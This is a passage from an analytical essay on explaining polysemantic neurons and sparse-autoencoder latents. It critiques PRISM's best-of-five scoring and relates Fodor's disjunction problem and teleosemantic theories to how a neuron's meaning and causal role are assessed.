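### Why the best of five is a generous measure

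PRISM is scored on the best of its five labels for each unit, while the single-label method has only one. If five useless labels score 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 by chance, their average is 0.5, as expected for useless labels, but the best scores 0.7.

PRISM's own checks show how large this effect is. When the researchers gave GPT-2 XL neurons labels from other neurons, the labels averaged 0.52, but the best of five scored 0.65. In another check, Gemini wrote labels for groups of random sentences, and the scores were 0.54 and 0.68. So wrong labels did as well under the best-of-five rule as OpenAI's real labels did with one attempt.

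The real labels still did much better than random labels taken from other neurons, raising the best score by 0.20 and the average by 0.13. If one random label would also score about 0.52, the single-label method gained about 0.12. PRISM's labels therefore contain real information, but its lead over the single-label method is smaller than the difference between 0.85 and 0.64 suggests.

The best-of-five figure also reflects only the best label. A set with one accurate label and four false ones could score as highly as a set with five accurate labels, yet PRISM is meant to find several concepts. The average measures that better. On GPT-2 XL, it is about the same as the single label's score. That is a respectable result if the labels name different concepts, because readers then get several labels that are each about as reliable as the single one. A more direct comparison would test the five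 labels together as one explanation, or give the older method five attempts.

### Whether different labels mean different concepts

PRISM always produces five labels, however many concepts the unit tracks, and this affects the polysemanticity score. Suppose a unit responds to cats and cars, and two labels have a similarity of 1 if they name the same concept and 0 otherwise. If the clustering produces three groups about cats and two about cars, four of the ten pairs of labels match and the score is 0.4. If it produces four groups about cats and one about cars for the same unit, six pairs match and the score is 0.6.

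Labels can also differ because they are wrong. For Llama neurons, a neuron's five labels were often about as similar to each other as labels chosen at random. The paper takes this to mean that the descriptions are unusually diverse. But the average Llama label had an AUC of only 0.52, so many of the labels may have little to do with the neurons. In that case, the low similarity isn't good evidence that the neurons are polysemantic.

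The Gemma Scope latents, by contrast, had the most similar labels of all, which suggests monosemantic units, but their average label had an AUC of 0.43, below chance. This shows that a latent's five labels can agree with each other and still be false. The scoring method may partly explain the low scores, because the published formula counts ties as failures. If a latent doesn't activate on either text, which is common, the comparison counts against the label. The paper treats the low scores as further evidence that neurons are easier to interpret than latents, but this conclusion would be more convincing if the test handled ties fairly.

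The paper also compared PRISM with human judgement on six units, with one of its co-authors as the judge. Without seeing PRISM's labels, the co-author labelled the five groups of passages for each unit and rated how varied they were. The ratings correlated highly with the polysemanticity scores. For one unit, both sets of labels were mostly about measurements of time. For another, both sets included special occasions and US presidents, but only the co-author's included encryption and only PRISM's included personal experiences. Six units and one judge, who also helped write the paper, are too few to establish how often people would agree with the score.

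NeuronScope (Liu et al., 2026) lets the number of concepts vary from neuron to neuron. It also tests each explanation against the neuron's activations and revises it, whereas PRISM writes each label once. Its explanations correlated significantly better with the real activations than those from single-pass methods.

### Weighing accuracy against length

All these methods can gain accuracy by adding concepts, and with enough concepts an explanation can fit any behaviour. La Rosa and Gilpin note that if formulas could be any length, the highest possible IoU would approach 1. For example, a unit might fire at random on ten images out of 1,000. If each of those ten has a combination of labels that no other image has, joining the ten combinations with OR gives a formula with a perfect IoU. The formula would be useless on new images. If it and the unit each picked out 1% of them independently,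 the expected overlap would give an IoU of about 0.005.

Even short formulas have some of this flexibility because the search has so many to choose from. With 1,198 concepts and three ways of joining them, there are about 15 billion formulas of up to three concepts.

Testing on new inputs reveals concepts that fitted only by accident. Oikarinen and Weng do this both when they decide whether to add a concept and when they score the finished explanation. To decide whether a concept that really does improve the fit is worth including, researchers also have to compare the gain with the added length. For unit 106, going from one concept to three raised the IoU by 0.035 per concept, while going from three to ten raised it by only 0.007 per concept. Three concepts would probably be enough for a reader who wants a rough idea of the unit.

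The methods set the length of an explanation differently. *CoSy* points out that in Mu and Andreas's method, the researcher sets it in advance. PRISM always gives five labels, and its best-of-five score would tend to rise if it gave ten. Only Oikarinen and Weng's rule requires each new concept to improve the explanation. Prediction scores usually don't penalize length, so a list of five unrelated concepts can score as well as a single concept.

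The right penalty also depends on what the explanation is for. Suppose a latent is either on or off, and 97% of its activations are on recipes and 3% on fraud. The explanation "recipes" would have a correlation of about $\sqrt{0.97}$, or 0.985, with its activation. Adding "fraud" could raise this by only 0.015, so a rule that requires a gain of more than 0.02 would leave it out. That is sensible for a quick summary, but an auditor would want the longer explanation.

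## Whether a polysemantic unit can be correctly explained

A list of concepts can predict a polysemantic unit's activations quite well. But one could argue that no list, however accurate, is a correct explanation:

1. To explain a unit correctly is to state what its activity means.
2. If a unit responds to two unrelated concepts, its activity doesn't settle which of them is present.
3. So its activity has no single meaning.
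4. So the unit has no correct explanation.

*Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* comes close to this conclusion. It treats a consistent meaning as necessary for a well-defined interpretation of a unit, because otherwise the unit's activity is ambiguous. Step 2 also appears in Zhang and Wang's argument about attribution.

### Predictions and tables of cases

Suppose a car has one warning light that comes on if the brake fluid is low or the handbrake is on. The manual's entry, "brake fluid low or handbrake on", is correct, although a driver who sees the light still has to find out which it is. Such an entry would be just as correct if the two conditions were unrelated, such as low brake fluid and a new phone message. Similarly, "fires on cats and on cars" can be a correct explanation of a neuron because it predicts when the neuron fires. Step 1 leaves out this kind of correctness.

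A defender of step 1 could object that accurate prediction is too weak a test of an explanation, since a table of every input on which the unit has ever fired would match the record perfectly and explain nothing. Unlike such a table, the description "cats and cars" applies to photographs not yet taken, and it could turn out to be false, for example if the neuron never fired on hairless cats.

The reply is stronger against long lists, since a list with enough concepts can fit any record. No sharp line separates such a list from a table of cases, but a list of two broad concepts is clearly not a table of cases.

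### What can settle which concept is present

Step 2 is plainly true only if "activity" means a single number and that number is the same for both concepts. It is false for the made-up unit whose activation is 1 on cats and 0.5 on cars. The well-known cat-and-car neuron is a harder case because *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) describes it as responding to cat paws and parts of cars with the same intensity.

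A researcher can also look at the neuron's inputs, as in *PURE*. In *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, Foote (2024) multiplies each input by its weight but keeps the products separate instead of adding them. Suppose a neuron receives inputs from detectors for whiskers, fur, wheels and windows, all with a weight of 1. A cat gives the products (1, 1, 0, 0) and a car gives (0, 0, 1, 1). Both add up to 2, so the activation is the same, but no detector contributes to both.

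Later layers can't use this information, because the neuron passes on only the sum. But they can read other neurons. Here are three made-up neurons that each respond to two concepts:

| Input | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Poem | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Every neuron is polysemantic, yet each concept has its own pattern. A later neuron can detect cats by computing

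$$\tfrac{1}{2}(A + B - C),$$

which is 1 for a cat and 0 for a car or a poem. Something similar seems to happen in brains. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite a study of the prefrontal cortex in which researchers could still decode the variables of a task after they excluded the individually selective neurons.

One neuron's activation can therefore be ambiguous even when the layer's state is not. Step 2 still holds for neuron A alone, so an attribution to neuron A is ambiguous.

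### "Cat or car" as a meaning

Step 3 doesn't follow from step 2. The word "parent" leaves open whether someone is a mother or a father, but it still has a single meaning. Neuron A's activity might likewise have the single meaning "cat or car".

Unlike cats and cars, mothers and fathers have something relevant in common. That difference is a good reason to call the neuron polysemantic, but not to call "cat or car" a false explanation of it. If "single meaning" requires a single human concept, then step 3 is true, but step 4 no longer follows, because a correct explanation may have two parts.

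A more practical objection is that a list doesn't help an auditor who needs to know which of the listed concepts is active. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests connecting a sparse autoencoder to a model while the model answers questions, to log the concepts active at each stage. If one latent responds to both cookery and fraud, its log entry would be "cookery or fraud", which would be true every time but of little use to an auditor looking for fraud.

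The explanation isn't incorrect just because the auditor needs more than it provides. Even if a latent fired only on fraud, its entry wouldn't show whether the model was planning fraud or warning a user about it. The paper describes a log of concepts as only a step towards a log of thoughts.

### Fodor's disjunction problem

Deciding what a neuron means is harder if it responds to only some cars. Suppose we show a network 1,000 photographs of cats and 1,000 of cars. One neuron fires on all the cats and on 50 of the cars, the only ones photographed from the front at dusk.

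| Explanation | Firings that fit it | Fitting photographs that activate the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| "Cat" | 95% | 100% |
| "Cat or car" | 100% | 52.5% |
| "Cat, or car from the front at dusk" | 100% | 100% |

If the correct explanation is the one that fits best, then the third explanation, the list, is correct. A list will always fit best because we can add any exception to it, but then no firing could be a mistake.

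Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, a name from Jerry Fodor's work in the 1980s. It arises for causal theories of mental content, which hold that a mental state is about whatever causes it in the right way. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, someone sees a fox in poor light and takes it for a dog, so the fox causes the same mental state that dogs have caused. A causal theory has to explain why that state means "dog", which makes the thought false, rather than "dog or fox", which would make it true. The encyclopedia's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) points out that the crudest causal theory would count every such error as correct.

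Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that a correlation between a neural network's internal state and a property can't determine what the state represents. They also cite a proof that the number of possible spurious correlations grows with model size, so a researcher who searches a larger model for matches will find more accidental ones.

Philosophers usually start out convinced that a particular mental state means "dog" and look for a theory that rules out "dog or fox". But nobody knows in advance that "cat or car" is the wrong answer for a neuron, so a theory that gives this answer for some neurons may be right about them.

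### Telling errors from meaning

The main proposals differ in what they take to fix a state's meaning. Applied to a neuron that fires on cats and on some cars, they give these results:

| What fixes the meaning | Cars are errors if | The neuron means "cat or car" if |
|---|---|---|
| Its causes in normal conditions | Only unusual photographs of cars activate it | Clear, ordinary ones do too |
| Its causes during learning | Cars never activated it during training | They did |
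| What training selected it for | Only its response to cats lowered the loss | Its responses to both did |
| How later layers use it | They treat every firing as a sign of a cat | They use other neurons to work out which it is |
| The cause on which the others depend | Cars activate it only because cats do | Neither response depends on the other |

**Normal conditions.** Dennis Stampe compared meaning to tree rings, which show a tree's age only if the weather has been normal. On this view, the neuron above means "cat" if dusk counts as abnormal. Fodor objected that we could equally say that a state means "dog" in good light and "dog or fox" in bad light. For a network, we must also choose which inputs are normal. The BERT neuron whose top sentences showed a different pattern in each dataset would have a different meaning depending on which dataset we treated as normal.

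Fred Dretske suggested that a teacher trains a learner's internal state to respond only to dogs, after which anything else that triggers it is an error. Fodor replied that learning has no clear end, though this matters less for a network if its developers freeze the weights after training. He also replied that a fox would have triggered the state during the lessons if one had appeared. This is a bigger problem for the neuron, because cars probably did appear in its training data and activate it. Nobody taught the neuron about cats either, since training labels correct the network's output and not its individual neurons.

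A column of mercury can measure temperature or air pressure, depending on its function. Teleosemantic theories similarly derive the meaning of a mental state from its function, which usually comes from natural selection. Landau and Keren draw on Nicholas Shea's version, in which functions can also come from learning, so a network could get them from training. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) also extends teleosemantic ideas to AI systems.

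A neuron's function would depend on which of its responses training favoured because they lowered the loss. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with a single neuron, where the loss is lower if the neuron fires on two unrelated features than if it fires on one. Training therefore selects the neuron for responding to both, and its function is to respond to "A or B". The theory thus supports a disjunctive meaning in this case, although it was meant to rule such meanings out.

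Researchers could look for signs of this by setting the neuron to zero only on photographs of cars. If accuracy on cars fell from 90% to 80%, the response was helping the network classify cars. If accuracy rose to 92%, it would be more natural to call the response an error. If accuracy did not change, the result would be unclear. Hu and colleagues note that later parts of a network can partly compensate for a missing component, by an amount that varies between inputs.

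**Use by later layers.** Teleosemantic theories differ on whether a state's meaning depends more on its causes or its uses. Their standard example is a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things, which are usually flies. Karen Neander holds that the frog's visual state means "small, dark, moving thing", because the visual system can't detect whether something is nutritious. Ruth Millikan holds that it means "frog food", because snapping feeds the frog only if the thing is food.

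The same disagreement arises for networks. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, mentions networks that distinguish wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Suppose a neuron fires on snow, and later layers use it to predict "wolf". Neander's and Millikan's views agree about everything this neuron does but differ about what it means. On Neander's view it means "snow", so firing on a husky in the snow is correct, while on Millikan's view it means "wolf", so the same firing is an error.

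Alarm calls illustrate how the use of a signal could distinguish errors from disjunctive meanings. In an example from *Teleosemantics*, monkeys run into trees when they hear a leopard alarm and look up when they hear an eagle alarm, and these responses determine what the calls mean. Suppose monkeys instead gave the same call for both predators. If listeners always ran into the trees, the call would mean "leopard", and calls about eagles would be false alarms. If listeners first looked for other clues, it would mean something closer to "leopard or eagle". Neuron A resembles the call in this second case because later layers read it together with B and C.

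**Asymmetric dependence.** Fodor's own proposal is that errors depend on the cause that fixes the meaning, but not the other way round. If a state means "dog", foxes trigger it only because dogs do, while dogs would trigger it even if foxes did not. Researchers could test for something similar by cutting a neuron's incoming connections. Suppose cats activate a neuron through a fur detector and an eye detector, either of which is enough to activate it, while cars activate it only because headlights set off the eye detector. Cutting the eye connection stops the response to cars but not to cats. Stopping the response to cats requires cutting both connections, which also stops the response to cars, so by this test cars are errors. If cars instead activate the neuron through a wheel detector, neither response depends on the other.

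One objection is that electrodes could trigger a brain state whether or not dogs trigger it. This objection applies even more clearly to neural networks, where a researcher can set any neuron to any value.

Philosophers haven't agreed on a solution to the disjunction problem. Causal theories also have to explain why a state means "dog" and not the pattern of light that a dog casts on the retina. For a neuron, the alternative to "cat" would be a pattern of pixels. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, call solving both problems at once "the hard problem", and they examine eight basic theories that use only probabilities and 240 hybrids. The problem is relevant to scores for neural units because specificity and sensitivity are probabilities too.

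Explaining a neuron may not require solving the disjunction problem. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance creating an exact physical copy of a person. On standard teleosemantic theories, the copy's thoughts have no content because the copy has no history. Similarly, someone could draw a network's weights at random and happen to match a trained network exactly. Its neurons would not have acquired functions through training, so on these theories they would have no meaning. But they would fire on the same inputs and have the same effects as the trained network's neurons, so any explanation of what a neuron responds to and does would be true of both networks.

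### Whether the neuron is the wrong unit

Another view is that correct explanations belong to directions, which are patterns across many neurons, and not to a single neuron, which is only one coordinate of the layer. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) describes features as directions. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* looks for monosemantic directions, starting from polysemantic neurons. Freiesleben argues that individual units are poor candidates for representing human concepts, because they often coactivate only weakly with a concept and don't play its functional role. He and colleagues report that in neuroscience, too, the activity of individual neurons is often not enough to explain how a system computes something.

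A small network in Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, is a clear example. One step of its computation is to check whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are equal. Two neurons do this together:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
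| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both neurons are 0 exactly when the inputs are equal. If the first neuron is 0, the inputs may still differ, so the second neuron is needed to tell. Geiger and colleagues hold that what a part of a system represents depends on the algorithm the system carries out. In this algorithm, the two neurons together represent whether the inputs are equal.

This is a good reason to explain larger units, but it doesn't support step 4. If we know what the directions mean, we can work out what each neuron responds to. In the earlier example of three features in two dimensions, the first neuron's value before any nonlinearity is

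$$0.5 \times \text{dogs} - \text{rain} + 0.5 \times \text{tax law}.$$

This is a complete and correct explanation of that value. It is less useful than separate explanations of the three directions, but it follows from them.

Researchers also have a lot of freedom in choosing directions. Geiger and colleagues show that the same system can have more than one exact description, each with its own variables, and warn that loose rules for matching variables to a system may allow too many claims about what it represents. Sparse autoencoders don't settle the choice either, and Hu and colleagues recommend treating the unit as a hypothesis to test. They also cite work that found interpretable neurons whose manipulation changed a model's behaviour, so the neuron will sometimes pass that test.

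### Three senses of "correct"

Much of the disagreement comes from using "correct" in different senses.

An explanation is correct in one sense if it predicts when the unit fires. A polysemantic unit can have an explanation that is fully correct in this sense, as long as the explanation lists every concept the unit fires for and describes any differences in how strongly it fires.

An explanation may instead be correct because it **identifies what is present** when the unit fires. If cats and cars produce the same activation, the activation alone can establish only that a cat or a car is present. A reader who knows that nine out of ten firings are on cats can still infer that the next one is 90% likely to be on a cat. To be certain which it is, the reader needs to use differences in activation, the neuron's inputs or other neurons. Step 2 is a serious problem for this sense of "correct", but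 only when the unit is considered alone.

Finally, an explanation may be correct because it **identifies the unit's causal role**. Hu and colleagues distinguish this from showing that the unit matters. Removing a neuron may reduce accuracy on cats, but several accounts of what the neuron does could explain that result. To identify its role, researchers have to predict which later quantities will change, and how.

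A polysemantic unit can meet this standard too. Suppose later layers calculate a score for each concept from neurons A, B and C:

$$\text{cat} = \tfrac{1}{2}(A + B - C), \qquad \text{car} = \tfrac{1}{2}(A + C - B), \qquad \text{poem} = \tfrac{1}{2}(B + C - A).$$

Raising neuron A by 1 always raises the scores for cat and car by ½ and lowers the score for poem by ½. This describes the neuron's causal role exactly, although no single concept does. The explanation "detects cats" would be wrong because it leaves out the effect on the scores for car and poem.

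Barez and colleagues define a polysemantic neuron as one that is highly active for two distinct concepts and whose activation, when changed, affects the model's behaviour in connection with both. A neuron that fires on cats and cars but affects only how the model handles cats would not count as polysemantic. "Fires on cats and cars" would be the correct explanation of its firing, and "helps the model recognise cats" could be the correct explanation of its causal role.

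The role may also depend on the task. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), Harding's criteria for representation include that the system uses the information to perform a particular task. A neuron could then represent cats when the task is to name animals and cars when the task is to name vehicles. The paper objects that tying representation to tasks makes claims about what a neuron represents less general. Knowing what the neuron represents in one task wouldn't show that it represents the same thing in another.

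Some polysemantic units may have effects that vary too much to describe briefly, but the same can be true of a unit that fires on only one concept. When Hoang and colleagues removed latents in different contexts, very few had a consistent effect on next-token scores.
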